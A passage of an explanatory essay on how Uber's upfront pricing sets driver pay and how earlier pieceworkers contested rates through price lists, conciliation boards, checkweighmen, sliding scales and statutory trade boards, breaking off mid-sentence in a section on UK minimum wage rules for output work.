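# Contesting algorithmic pay: how platform rates are set, whether they are fair, and how workers can challenge them

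## Piece rates, pay-setting algorithms and what it means to contest a rate

A piece rate is pay for each unit of work done, such as a garment, a ton of coal or a taxi trip, rather than for time. Garment workers, coal miners and farmhands worked for piece rates long before smartphones, and ride and food delivery apps now pay in much the same way. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) describes such work as a contemporary form of piecework, in which companies like Uber pay by the task and people sign up partly for the freedom to choose when and where they work.

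For years Uber used a rate card, a published tariff with a fixed sum per mile and per minute for every driver in a market. Since 2022 it has moved many drivers to upfront pricing, in which software calculates one total for each trip from a formula that Uber does not disclose, and the driver accepts or declines the offer. The British version, which reached London in early 2023, is called dynamic pricing. Many drivers complain that their pay has dropped, that they can no longer tell how it is calculated, and that nobody at the company will discuss it. Earlier pieceworkers had very similar complaints, and some won ways to have a rate checked, disputed and changed.

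### Why piece rates cause disputes

Once an hourly wage is agreed, working out the pay takes little more than a clock. With a piece rate, somebody also has to decide what counts as one finished piece and how long a reasonable worker needs for it, and the answer varies with the material, the machine and the day.

*Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942) describes workers' complaints about incentive pay in American factories. Agents of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, where Joiner and Kennedy worked, visited 66 plants and interviewed union officials, managers and arbitrators. The study aimed to record workers' views, so the complaints come mostly from one side. In many plants an engineer timed the job with a stopwatch, added allowances for fatigue and delay, and adjusted the result after judging whether the worker was slow or fast. Workers distrusted this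 guesswork, and they distrusted the elaborate bonus plans even more, because these converted output into special units such as the "manit" and the "B-hour". Few could check their pay against their output, and many suspected that the arithmetic concealed cuts. The same workers often saw simple piece rates, which anyone could multiply out, as logical and necessary.

Workers also complained about waiting. An employer who pays by the piece has the same labour cost per unit however slowly the work arrives, so the worker bears most of the loss when a machine breaks down or the next bundle is late. Some workers told the Bureau that their employers put up with inefficient production for this reason. Some unions negotiated an hourly rate for time lost to breakdowns or a lack of work.

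When workers sped up and earned more than the local norm, some employers cut the rate to bring earnings back down, so workers did more for the same money. Managers in several plants reported that output rose by 20 to 30 percent as soon as they guaranteed a rate for the duration of a job, which suggests how much effort workers had held back for fear of a cut. Economists call this pattern of rate cuts and withheld effort the ratchet effect. Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) argue in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* that it is inevitable in a competitive market, where firms cut rates and workers restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves. They allow for exceptions where competition is weaker. According to *When Piece Rates Work*, Lancashire cotton spinning was an exception because firms and workers negotiated lists of standard rates and both had reasons to stick to them.

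Not every rate reduction is a cut in this sense. Unions accepted that an employer could revise a rate when a new machine made the job easier. They fought over less clear cases, such as when a worker invented a shortcut and lost the benefit at the next time study.

### One trip under two systems

A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes is a convenient example for comparing pay systems. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2022), which raised the city's minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers, used this trip as its illustration and put the minimum at $27.15. At the rates in the Commission's *Industry Notice 26-03* (2026), the minimum for the same trip is about $30.05.

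London had no such floor built into its rate card. Phillips (2018), in *Fare changes in Greater London*, announced Uber's card for the city from 14 March 2018: a base of £2.50, plus £1.25 per mile and £0.15 per minute, with a minimum fare of £5. For the example trip the passenger's fare, before any surge, comes to

£2.50 + (7.5 × £1.25) + (30 × £0.15) = £16.38.

Uber then deducted its share of the fare, known as the take rate. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of British drivers' own trip records, reports that this was a fixed commission of 20%, later raised to 25%. At 25% the driver receives £12.28. Anyone with the card can calculate that figure, so a driver who receives £11 knows that something is wrong.

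Under upfront pricing, the driver sees a single sum for the trip, such as £14. Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), written for British drivers, lists some of the inputs: the time of day, the trip's distance and duration, surge at busy times, the distance to the pick-up, and how busy the destination is. It doesn't say how much each one counts. In *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), written for American drivers, Uber says it no longer posts time and distance rates because drivers see the fare on every request before accepting it. That is a real gain, since most American drivers used to learn the fare and destination only after accepting, but the fare alone doesn't show drivers how Uber calculated it.

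The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported how the change affected Sam Vance, a full-time driver in Columbus, Ohio. For an 8.8-mile airport trip, the passenger paid $22, of which Vance got $6, Uber took $9, and the rest went to fees and tax. Vance estimated that the old rates would have paid roughly $9. Uber replied that Vance's trips were not necessarily representative of its usual take. Two screenshots from one driver cannot disprove that, but they do show that Uber can take about 41% of what a passenger pays for a single trip, which was not possible under a fixed 25% commission.

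The hourly value of the trip depends on which minutes count. Engaged time runs from accepting a job to finishing it, while logged-in time also includes waiting for the next job. Suppose the driver needs 6 minutes to reach the passenger and has waited 30 minutes for the offer.

| Minutes counted | Rate card, £12.28 | Upfront offer, £14 | Upfront offer, £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the car (30) | £24.56 an hour | £28.00 | £20.00 |
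| Engaged time (36) | £20.47 | £23.33 | £16.67 |
| Logged-in time (66) | £11.16 | £12.73 | £9.09 |

These sums are before fuel, insurance and wear on the car. A half-hour wait is a reasonable assumption, since the drivers Binns and colleagues studied spent more time waiting than carrying passengers in most months after the start of 2023. Between 2020 and 2024 they earned an average of £29.46 per engaged hour and £15.98 per logged-in hour. The 258 drivers had volunteered their data through a campaigning organisation, Worker Info Exchange, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most, but the gap between the two figures comes from whether waiting time is counted. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time includes the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber still pays only for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself.

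### Dynamic pay, personalised pay and discrimination

Pay is dynamic when it changes with time, place and demand but not with the person. A trip might pay £14 at six on a Friday evening and £10 at eleven on a Tuesday morning, but any driver in the same place at the same moment would get the same offer. Pay is personalised when it depends on data about the individual worker, so one driver might be offered £14 and another £10 for the same trip at six on that Friday.

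Personalised pay would probably work through the reservation wage, the lowest sum at which a given worker will accept a task. Kala (2025), an economist's study of Uber's American switch, conjectures that the algorithm infers each driver's reservation wage from past behaviour, above all from rejected offers. Drivers who turn down a lot of work would get better offers, and those who take nearly everything would get worse ones. This would be the old ratchet applied to individual drivers. When a factory owner cut the rate for a job, everyone on that job could see it and object together, but if a platform cut the rate for one willing driver, that driver would have nothing to compare it with. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch raised this possibility with The Markup in 2022, but said there was no evidence Uber was doing it and that the secrecy made it impossible to check.

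Dynamic pay and personalised pay are hard to tell apart from outside the company. Two drivers may see different sums because one is further from the passenger, which is dynamic pay. To rule this out, some drivers have laid their phones on one table with the app running, and San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports that the same rides came up at different fares. Distance cannot explain the difference, but it still might not be personalisation, since a company testing prices at random would produce the same result without using anyone's history.

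People also use the terms differently. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, calls the whole system Uber has used since 2023 "dynamic pay". In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal coined the title phrase to describe using granular data to produce unpredictable, variable and personalised pay for similar work, which covers both kinds. Uber's own name for its British system does not make clear which kind it is.

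The word "discrimination" in Dubal's phrase comes from price discrimination, where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. It need not involve race or sex. Two white men of the same age could get different offers for the example trip because one has refused more work. But a purely dynamic formula that paid less for trips from certain districts could disadvantage an ethnic group whose members mostly drive there, without using any data about individuals. A worker who suspects the first kind of discrimination has to compare two drivers, while one who suspects the second has to compare groups.

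### Four tests of fairness

People who call a rate unfair can mean different things. The most familiar complaint is about the level of pay, or whether the work brings in enough after the driver's costs. The answer can depend on whether pay is measured over engaged or logged-in time. If every line of the 2018 London card were halved, the example trip would pay £6.14, or £5.58 per logged-in hour. The card would clearly be worse, but only in its level of pay, because every driver would still get the same sum and could still calculate it in advance.

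Pay for the same task can be unequal even when its level is acceptable. If Uber offers one driver £16 for a trip and another £14 for the same trip, both get more than the £12.28 on the rate card, and the second driver still has a grievance. Some would call it minor, since both drivers accepted freely and neither is worse off than before. But the £2 gap may reflect only how badly one of them needs the work, rather than any difference in the work.

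Pay is predictable if workers can tell beforehand what a job will pay, so that they can plan where and when to work. An offer of £14 to everyone at six o'clock and £10 to everyone at seven passes the equal-pay test but may still be unpredictable. To measure predictability, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, with more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, and used them to predict the next year's pay. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. Models trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, the year dynamic pricing began, which is far worse than guessing the average. Models trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024. The new prices therefore follow a pattern that drivers may in time learn, although each driver has only their own records and the models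 had those of many drivers. The study's design cannot rule out other causes for the break in 2023, such as changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

Fair procedure depends on whether workers have a say in the rate, receive reasons and notice, and can take objections to someone independent. The 2018 card does well on predictability but badly on procedure, because Uber set it alone and announced it in a blog post. It raised rates in some areas, but that doesn't make the procedure fairer. A rate that a union has negotiated and an arbitrator has reviewed can be procedurally fair and still be too low to live on.

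### What it takes to contest a rate

Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn how a company set a rate, challenge it before someone who can change it, and obtain a remedy. All three are necessary. For example, a driver who can file a complaint but doesn't know how the company set the rate has no facts to support the complaint, and a full explanation doesn't help if there is nobody to complain to.

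The New York dress trade around 1940 shows how this could work for prices that changed constantly. Joiner and Kennedy describe how each craft in a workshop usually had a price committee, which met the employer as often as necessary to settle prices for individual garments. If they could not agree, the union's business agent stepped in, and after that a Price Adjustment Bureau gave an impartial decision. In factories where management set the rates alone, unions often settled for advance notice of 20 hours to two weeks and a right of appeal. Some preferred this because their leaders feared that an official who had helped to set a rate could hardly represent a member who objected to it. Unions in mass production also could not afford enough technical staff to match the company's time-study department.

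Vance told The Markup that when Uber showed a trip to several drivers at once, they had a second or two to read the offer before somebody else took it. A British driver who accepted a trip and later challenged the pay told Binns and colleagues that Uber replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it".

Labour lawyers distinguish rights disputes from interests disputes. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Collective Disputes Over Health and Safety Issues* (2011) defines a rights dispute as one over the application or interpretation of existing rights in a law, a contract or a collective agreement, and an interests dispute as one over creating new rights or changing old ones. A rights dispute over pay is about whether the company applied the agreed rate correctly, while an interests dispute is about what the rate should be.

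The example trip can produce a rights dispute even under upfront pricing. Uber promises British drivers that it will recalculate the payment if a trip takes at least 20% and at least 10 minutes longer than estimated. If traffic stretches the 30-minute trip to 42 minutes, a driver who receives only the original £14 has a claim. At 38 minutes the driver would have no claim, because the delay is under 10 minutes. A tribunal needs the estimate, the actual duration and the rule to find for the driver. Working out how much Uber owes is harder, because the recalculated sum includes "any dynamic adjustments in the upfront price", and only Uber knows what those were.

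Suppose instead that London's drivers want every such trip to pay at least £15. No existing term gives them that, so this is an interests dispute, and a court has no contract term to enforce. The usual route is collective bargaining, backed in many countries by the right to strike. A conciliator may help the two sides keep talking, a mediator may propose terms they are free to refuse, and an arbitrator can impose a decision. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that the International Labour Organization's experts generally oppose compulsory arbitration of interests disputes, because it stops the parties from agreeing the terms themselves. By contrast, a court or an arbitrator normally decides rights disputes.

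A rate card makes it easy to tell which kind of dispute a worker has. Under upfront pricing, the only agreed rate is usually the sum on the phone, so a driver who has received that sum has no claim under the contract, however the software calculated it. Bargaining over that single price doesn't help either, because it lapses with the offer. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* describes the company as looking at conditions "by the second", whereas a garment price lasted at least for the run of that model. The older methods gave workers time to object and a price that stayed fixed while they did. Can workers who have neither still challenge a price that an undisclosed formula sets in seconds?

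## Price lists and conciliation boards, 1806 to 1914

In 1806 Napoleon gave the silk city of Lyon a special court for workshop disputes, the conseil de prud'hommes. According to Craig (1992), the people of Lyon had asked for the court, and it was modelled on an older body that had served the city's silk trade before the Revolution. Merchants, who supplied the silk and sold the cloth, held five of the nine seats. Master weavers, who ran the workshops, held four, and the journeymen who worked for them had none. France's present labour courts, in which employers and workers each elect half the judges, resulted from a century of change and social conflict, as Kieffer argues in *La législation prud'homale de 1806 à 1907*.

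Joseph Weeks studied industrial arbitration for the state of Pennsylvania, and Wright's *Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration* (1881) reprints his report, which describes the French councils in the 1870s. By then employers and workers had equal numbers of members, and the government named the president. Either an employer or a worker could bring a case, and the other had to answer it. The council tried to get them to agree, first in private and then in an open sitting. If both attempts failed, it gave a judgment with the same force as any other court's. In 1847 the 69 councils in France received 19,271 cases, settled 17,951 in private and gave judgment in 529.

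A council could deal with almost anything that happened in a workshop, but it could not fix future rates unless both sides agreed. A weaver could therefore get a ruling if his merchant had underpaid him for a finished length of cloth, but not if he thought the price itself was too low.

Citéco's *Revolt of the canuts in Lyon* records that Lyon's weavers, the canuts, were paid by the piece and wanted a guaranteed minimum. By 1831 orders were falling, and according to Musées Gadagne's *The Canut Revolts* (2020) the weavers looked back fondly to Napoleon's Empire, when official tariffs had guaranteed their pay. In October the prefect, the government's chief official in the district, set up a board of merchants and weavers to supervise a minimum tariff. *Silk Workers' Revolts* calls this board essentially a revival of the prud'hommes and names three master weavers who helped to draw up the prices.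 The manufacturers objected and many refused to pay. Only the prefect had the authority to enforce the tariff. When the weavers revolted in November, his superiors in the government crushed the revolt and annulled the tariff.

English law had the same gap. An Act of 1824 let magistrates and referees settle disputes over work already done, but forbade them to set the price of future work without the consent of both sides. *The English origins of Australian Federal Arbitration* (Fisher, 2001) explains that lawyers of the time understood arbitration only as a way to settle disputes over existing contracts. Parliament repeated the ban in 1867. Employers and workers hardly used the Act, and the bodies that did set future prices developed without help from the law.

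### Nottingham, 1860: settling prices by agreement

Nottingham's hosiery trade had a violent history, and six people were hanged in 1816 for breaking machines. In 1860 a single branch of the trade had three strikes, one of them eleven weeks long, and the manufacturers considered locking out the whole workforce. A. J. Mundella, a hosiery manufacturer and later a member of Parliament, had heard of the French councils, and he and two colleagues instead invited about a dozen union leaders to talk. Their Board of Arbitration and Conciliation first met on 3 December 1860, according to Knitting Together's *Board of Arbitration and Conciliation for the Hosiery Trade*.

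The board had eleven manufacturers and eleven workers, and each side elected its own members for a year. A complaint went first to the board's two secretaries, one from each side. If they could not settle it, it went to a committee of two employers and two workers, which had no power to impose a settlement. If the dispute was still unresolved, it went to the full board, which met every quarter and required the grievance in writing a week beforehand. Anyone who wanted to raise or lower a price had to give a month's notice. Workers kept working in the meantime, and the board refused to hear from men on strike.

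The rules gave a casting vote to the chairman, Mundella, who was also an employer. He used it twice, and both times it caused trouble. The members then gave up voting and talked until they agreed, a method the workers called "a long jaw". Delegations of workers stated their case before the board began its other business. When employers blamed foreign competition for a low price, the board sent two workers to France and a third to Germany to see what manufacturers there paid, and laid foreign goods on the table for comparison.

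Crompton reports in *Industrial Conciliation* (1876) that the board kept agreed prices for 6,000 articles, and that some of these prices lasted two or three years. He argued that piecework could be fair only if the price stayed fixed for a time or changed by some known principle. A trade could evidently negotiate thousands of prices, as long as each lasted long enough to justify the effort of negotiating it.

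The hosiery board's decisions were not legally binding. One branch of about 200 men walked out after the rest of the board voted down their demand, found that neither their fellow workers nor the public supported them, and asked to come back. Mundella relied on employers to make other employers comply and on unions to do the same with workers. Crompton was a sympathetic source, since he served as referee for a similar board in the Nottingham lace trade. Weeks also judged the hosiery board a complete success, and it lasted until 1884.

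### Wolverhampton, 1864: the umpire and the contract

In 1863 a strike stopped building work in Wolverhampton for seventeen weeks. The next March six employers and six carpenters met to prevent another. They decided to choose an outside chairman before discussing anything else, so each side wrote down six names. The first name on both lists was Rupert Kettle, a county court judge.

Kettle wanted decisions that a court would enforce. The delegates agreed a code of working rules, and every employer posted it in the workshop. One rule sent any dispute to the twelve delegates as arbitrators and, if they could not reach a majority, to the umpire. Since the posted code formed part of each carpenter's contract, an award under it was enforceable like any other contractual debt. The umpire had to call a hearing within seven days of a complaint. Both sides had to produce any relevant documents the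 arbitrators asked for, and an arbitrator who was a party to the dispute had to step aside. The decision followed within three days of the last sitting.

Under the code, carpenters were paid by the hour, so it is a precedent for procedure but not for setting piece rates. In its first case, a master builder and his men disagreed over the rule on a winter bonus of a halfpenny an hour for work on unprotected buildings. After both sides had spoken, the arbitrators gave their opinions one by one, and Kettle decided that the men had read the rule correctly. The builder paid at once. This was a rights dispute, but Crompton reports that the real difficulties soon proved to be over future wages and prices. The delegates also found it too troublesome to call thirteen people together over minor disputes, so they added a first stage in which one employer and one worker tried to reach a settlement. Kettle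 said this stage proved more useful than the arbitration rule.

According to Fisher, Kettle's ideas also shaped the Arbitration (Masters and Workmen) Act of 1872, which for the first time let an arbitrator's decision on future wages become an enforceable term of employment. The employer had to give each worker a printed copy of the agreement, and the worker had 48 hours to refuse it. Weeks could not find any case in which the Act had been used, though Fisher traces Australia's later compulsory arbitration to it.

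One reason for this neglect was that contracts were short. Under the Wolverhampton code either side could end the job with one working day's notice, so an enforceable wage bound an employer only until the next evening. Crompton had a more basic objection. Kettle believed that an umpire could apply the rules of economics almost as easily as a craftsman uses a spirit level. Crompton called this a dangerous fallacy, because no economic rule determines a fair wage, and he feared that lawyers would burden the trades with precedents and advocacy. He thought the rule book should name the umpire, to remind both sides that there was a last resort, but that the umpire should stay away until needed.

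### The iron board and the evidence for a wage

The North of England iron trade tested these methods on a much larger scale. Iron prices rose and fell violently, and most workers had recently arrived in the district. Some of those involved went to Nottingham to study Mundella's board, and the trade set up its own in March 1869. Each ironworks sent one employer and one worker, whom the workforce chose by secret ballot whether or not they belonged to the union. If one of the two missed a meeting, the other could not vote. A standing committee handled disputes at single works and settled more than forty in 1875. Questions the board could not resolve went to an independent referee, whose decision was final. Both sides shared the costs, and members received an attendance payment and their rail fares. By the end of 1875 the board covered 35 works and 13,000 subscribing workers.

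The arbitrators' hardest task was to set the general wage, for which they had no agreed principle. They usually looked at what the product sold for. In a well-known coal case, Kettle looked for a date when both sides had been content with wages, worked out the ratio of wages to prices at that date, and adjusted it for later changes such as shorter hours. Suppose hewers had earned 5 shillings a day when coal sold for 10 shillings a ton. If the price rose to 12 shillings, the same ratio would give them 6 shillings a day.

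Employers objected that the selling price was a trade secret, so the boards elected an accountant who swore not to reveal the details. The accountant inspected the books and reported only the average selling price for the dates in question. The arbitrators never saw the accounts, and nobody could trace an individual sale. The calculation excluded costs and profits unless both sides agreed to include them.

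Representatives of the Staffordshire pottery workers objected to this method. They argued that pottery had no single selling price, because quality varied so much between manufacturers, and that the method made workers depend on whichever figures the employers chose to disclose.

### The cotton lists

In Lancashire cotton spinning, pay was set mainly by price lists. *When Piece Rates Work* traces the first Bolton list to 1813. A strike in 1822 and 1823 produced a revised version that paid less per pound of yarn on longer machines, because they spun more at once. Oldham got its permanent list in 1872 after a strike involving about 200 mills and 20,000 workers. By the end of the century these two lists set the earnings of about three quarters of Lancashire's spinners. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the leading historians of British trade unions, admitted that they were "still perplexed on certain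 points" after long study of the lists.

The arithmetic was simpler in principle. The Oldham list began with a standard weekly wage and divided it by the amount that a given machine should normally produce. In January 1895 the Bolton spinners' union put a sum of this kind to candidates for the post of general secretary. A spinner works a pair of mules, machines whose carriages draw out the yarn one "stretch" at a time. The working week is 56½ hours, of which 3 hours 40 minutes go on cleaning, stoppages and the removal of finished yarn. That leaves 190,200 seconds. At four stretches every 75 seconds, the week's output is

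190,200 ÷ 75 × 4 = 10,144 stretches.

The gross wage is to be £3 9s 7d, which is 835 old pence (12 pence made a shilling and 20 shillings a pound). The price per 100 stretches is therefore

835 ÷ 101.44 = 8.23 pence.

Now suppose the mules speed up to four stretches every 70 seconds, which raises weekly output by about 7 percent. The Bolton list had no clause about speed, so the price stayed the same and the spinner kept the whole gain. The Oldham list had a clause that divided the gain between spinner and employer. The table compares both lists, assuming an equal division under Oldham's, with an employer who cuts the rate until the weekly wage returns to its old level.

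| Treatment of the faster mule | Price per 100 stretches | Spinner's gross wage |
|---|---|---|
| Price unchanged, as at Bolton | 8.23d | £3 14s 7d |
| Gain divided equally | 7.96d | £3 12s 1d |
| Rate cut to restore the old wage | 7.68d | £3 9s 7d |

The middle row has a lower price and a higher wage. The same thing happened in weaving over a longer period. *The Cotton Trade in England* gives figures for one mill in Hyde, where each worker wove about 131 yards a week in 1814 and 540 in 1890. The price per yard fell by more than half, while weekly earnings rose from 14 shillings to between 17s 3d and 22s 6d, even though the working week became much shorter. A falling piece rate is therefore poor evidence of a pay cut without figures for output and hours.

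Mills rarely matched the list's assumptions, since bad cotton snapped more often and old machines ran slowly. Both the employers' associations and the unions therefore employed full-time experts. When a spinner's earnings dropped, one expert from each side visited the mill, and together they worked out how much of the loss was due to the cotton or the machinery. The employer then raised the list price by that percentage. If the employer had improved the machines so that output rose with no extra strain on the spinner, the experts allowed a deduction.

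The unions chose their experts by examination. In 1895, thirteen candidates had the morning and afternoon for arithmetic and an essay, and later argued with examiners who played the part of employers. Their marks ranged from 195 to 630 out of 800, and the job went to an old and respected official who came second with 610.

Changes to the list itself went to a different body, an occasional conference of leading employers and union officials. Wages across the trade also rose or fell by a percentage applied to the list prices. After a twenty-week stoppage, the Brooklands Agreement of 1893 limited that adjustment to one change a year of at most 5 percent and created a grievance procedure. In the Durham and Northumberland coalfields, too, one board settled the county wage and a separate joint committee applied it to particular pits. The committee went on sitting even when the board broke down.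 Its members knew the trade and had no stake in the cases, but every dispute meant bringing witnesses to Newcastle, and some cases waited months for a hearing.

The lists did not protect everyone who did the work. Spinners hired assistants, called piecers, and paid them out of their gross wage. Although the Oldham list in principle gave piecers a share of the standard earnings, *When Piece Rates Work* reports that spinners in effect paid them by time and could drive them harder without sharing the gain. Employers also evaded the lists. Some Oldham firms bought cheaper cotton, which broke more often, so the spinner's team had to mend more threads. Some Bolton firms paid for a coarser yarn than the spinners had made.

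### The checkweighman and the particulars clause

An agreed rate is of little use to a worker who cannot check the quantity. Coal miners earned a rate per ton, but the mine owner's clerk weighed the tubs at the surface and made deductions for stone and dirt while the miner was underground. A miner on 1s 6d a ton who sent up 20 tons in a week should have received 30 shillings. If the clerk recorded 19 tons, the miner lost 1s 6d and had no way to prove it.

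The miners' remedy was the checkweighman, whom they chose and paid to stand at the weighing machine and keep a separate record. An Act of 1860 gave them the right to appoint one, but only from among the mine's own workers, whom the owner could dismiss. Under the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887, if a majority of the miners paid by the ton elected a checkweighman by ballot, he could recover a share of his wages from all of them, including those who had voted against him. He checked the weights that both sides used to calculate pay and was present when the owner's clerk recorded them, but he had no say over the rate.

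Weavers had a similar problem with the description of the cloth. Their pay for a piece depended on its width, length, yarn thickness, and number of cross-threads, or "picks". On one Lancashire list, a 37-yard piece paid 8.92d at 14 picks to the quarter inch and 9.47d at 14.9 picks. A weaver who did not know the exact specification could lose half a penny, about 6 percent, without noticing.

The Factory and Workshop Act of 1891 included what became known as the particulars clause, which required employers in the main weaving trades to give pieceworkers enough written detail with each job to work out what they would earn. Parliament extended the duty to other textile workers in 1895 and let the Home Secretary apply it to further trades. Factory inspectors could prosecute employers who failed to comply. The clause didn't require a fair price, or even a negotiated one, but workers who had the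 rate and the specification on paper could calculate their pay at home and take the calculation to a union expert.

### Sliding scales

Arbitrators repeatedly relied on the selling price, so some coal and iron districts replaced them with a formula based on it. These sliding scales raised or lowered wages by a set percentage whenever the average selling price crossed a set mark. If a scale moved wages by 7.5 percent for each shilling on the price of a ton, a fall in the price of coal from 14 shillings to 10 would cut wages by 30 percent. A minimum that took effect at 12 shillings would limit the cut to 15 percent.

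South Wales adopted such a scale, with a minimum and a maximum, after a strike of 120,000 workers in 1875. The next year wages fell by as much as 30 percent in some places, but union members voted 18,475 to 8,934 to keep the scale. By late 1877 coal had become so cheap that the owners asked the men to lower the minimum by 5 percent, and the men agreed. Durham adopted a scale for two years from March 1877, after a series of arbitrated reductions.

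Sliding scales appealed because they tied wages to the selling price of coal, so nobody had to argue about pay every few months. A scale settled in advance how wages would change in good and bad times, and a sworn accountant could supply the price. But miners bore the risk of a falling price although they had no say in what the owner charged. An owner who undercut a rival could expect wages to fall with the price, which covered part of the discount. The formula also left out the cost of food and the difficulty of the seam. The South Staffordshire scale of 1874 soon ran into trouble because the price of coal fell much further than anyone had expected.

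Miners increasingly demanded a living wage that did not depend on the price of coal. In 1898 South Wales miners struck for months against the scale that tied their pay to that price. They lost, but a conciliation board replaced the scale in 1903. The minimum wage, which the miners had once agreed to lower, had become the main point of the dispute. Present-day proposals to guarantee drivers a share of the fare also tie pay to a selling price.

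### Did boards need strong unions and good trade?

Critics argued that the boards worked only where a union could hold its members to an unwelcome award, and only while rising prices gave both sides something to share. The first claim is largely right. The first iron board in South Staffordshire represented only the union and the employers' association, and it collapsed because it could not bind workers outside the union. Kettle said he knew of no body except the unions that could organise the election of workers' delegates, and Crompton saw no way to bind workers to a board's decision without unions or some similar organisation. Wright included a survey of the 1870s that found no boards among farm labourers and almost none among unskilled workers. Coverage was also narrow in cotton, where the young women who spun on simpler machines had no union and not much influence over their rates.

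The evidence on how the state of trade affected the boards is mixed. The North of England iron board raised the rate for puddling, the heaviest furnace work, from 8 shillings a ton in 1869 to 13s 3d in 1873, then cut it by 47 percent to 7 shillings by 1878, with only brief local stoppages. Durham miners accepted repeated arbitrated cuts between 1874 and 1877. Weeks took this as proof that boards could survive a slump.

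A less flattering explanation is that arbitrators may have awarded roughly what a strike would have produced. Joseph Chamberlain, who presided over the second South Staffordshire board, told its members in 1878 that when considering a proposed cut he had asked himself what would happen if there were no board. He concluded that the men would have to give in, and he let this weigh heavily in his decision. If so, workers saved the cost of a strike but got little that they could not have won by force, and employers had good reason to stay loyal to the board in a slump.

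Employers who could win without arbitration had no need to agree to it, as Northumberland's miners found in 1877. The owners sought a pay cut that year, 12,000 of the 14,000 miners struck, and after several weeks the two sides went to arbitration. The umpire found for the men. In November the owners gave notice of a 12.5 percent cut and refused to arbitrate. The miners offered to accept 10 percent at once and let an umpire decide the rest, but the owners refused, and after eight weeks on strike the men went back at the full reduction. Workers also broke awards, as in North Wales, where colliers rejected a reduction and struck for three months.

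Cotton spinning offers the best evidence of a lasting gain, because the lists bound employers in good years and bad. *When Piece Rates Work* reports that between 1830 and 1850 output per worker grew by about 2 percent a year while spinners' earnings stagnated, which suggests that employers were cutting rates as output rose. Between 1870 and 1913, with the lists in force, output per worker grew by about 1.3 percent a year and real earnings by about 1.5 percent. The comparison can't show that the lists alone caused the change, because spinners also moved between towns less than before, each district specialised in its own kind of yarn, and firms and workers could see when somebody broke the agreement. Spinners in Fall River, Massachusetts, had brought the same ideas about standard rates from Lancashire, but they changed mills and occupations far more often. Wage lists never became as well established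 there, and employers kept cutting rates.

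## Wage boards and arbitration courts created by law, 1894 to 2016

The voluntary boards could not compel an employer to take part, and Northumberland's coal owners stayed away in 1877. From the 1890s, several governments gave such bodies legal force.

New Zealand's Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Act of 1894 was the first of these laws. It let a registered union bring an employer before a conciliation board and then before a court made up of a judge and one nominee each from the unions and the employers. The court's award was binding, and neither side could stop work while a case was in progress. Australia's Conciliation and Arbitration Act of 1904 created a similar federal court for disputes that crossed state borders. Under these laws, a union could ask a judge for a higher rate without the employer's agreement, which English law had required in 1824.

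Britain gave legal force only to minimum rates, and only in trades where pay was very low.

### The British trade boards

The UK Parliament's *Trade Boards Act 1909* applied at first to four trades, which Schools History's *Trade Board Act 1909* lists as chain-making, ready-made tailoring, paper-box making, and machine-made lace and finishing. Women did much of this work, often at home, and few of them had a union strong enough to bargain. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce and labour, could propose adding a trade if wages in any branch of it were exceptionally low compared with other employment, but Parliament had to confirm the addition.

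Each trade board had equal numbers of employers' and workers' representatives, and a smaller number of independent members appointed by the government. The independents had the deciding votes, so neither side could block a rate by refusing to agree. The board had to fix a minimum hourly rate and could also fix minimum piece rates. It could vary either kind by process, district or class of worker. Before fixing a rate, it had to announce its proposal and allow three months for objections. The Board of Trade normally made the rate compulsory for every employer in the trade six months after the trade board gave notice of the final rate, so a new rate took at least nine months to gain full force.

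An employer who then paid less risked a fine of up to £20, plus up to £5 for each day the underpayment continued after conviction. The court could also order back pay, and the worker could still sue separately. Hansard (1909), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the bill put the burden of proof on the employer. That mattered to a homeworker who kept no records and feared losing her next bundle of work.

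### The ordinary-worker test

A board could set an hourly minimum for tailoring much more easily than it could set a piece rate for every coat. If it set only an hourly rate, an employer could still pay by the piece, but the piece rate had to be high enough for an "ordinary worker" to earn at least the hourly minimum.

Suppose the minimum was 12 pence an hour and an ordinary box-maker finished eight boxes an hour. The employer had to pay at least 1½ pence a box. A beginner who finished five boxes in an hour earned 7½ pence and had no claim, because the test applied to the price per box, not to her earnings. The *Trade Boards Act 1918* let boards protect her by fixing a guaranteed hourly rate for pieceworkers. With a guarantee of 9 pence, the employer would have had to add 1½ pence to her pay for that hour.

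Whether a price was fair depended on who counted as an ordinary worker. When an MP asked the government for the definition in February 1912, the minister replied that the Act had none, that the Wholesale Clothiers' Federation had asked for one, and that the Board of Trade had no power to supply it (Hansard, 1912). The boards defined the term themselves. A notice in The London Gazette (1922), the official journal for public announcements, described an ordinary worker as one of ordinary skill and experience in the type of work concerned. Another notice in The Gazette instructed employers to ignore the earnings of learners and infirm workers when they checked a price. Without that rule, a fair price would have looked too low in a workshop full of beginners.

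The test turned part of an interests dispute into a question of fact, because a magistrate who could not say what a coat was worth could still hear evidence of how many coats a competent tailor made in an hour. An employer who wanted certainty could ask the board to set a special piece rate for its own workers.

### Rated output work

Britain's present minimum wage has a similar rule for "rated output work", the law's term for piecework in which the employer neither sets nor controls the worker's hours, as with some homeworkers. If the employer sets the hours, it must pay at least the minimum wage for every hour, however little the worker produces.

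The employer first has to find the average hourly output. *The National Minimum Wage Regulations 2015* (2015) require a test on all the workers who do the job, or on a sample that is representative in speed, in similar physical conditions. The employer may instead adjust the result of a test on similar work. The lowest lawful piece rate is then

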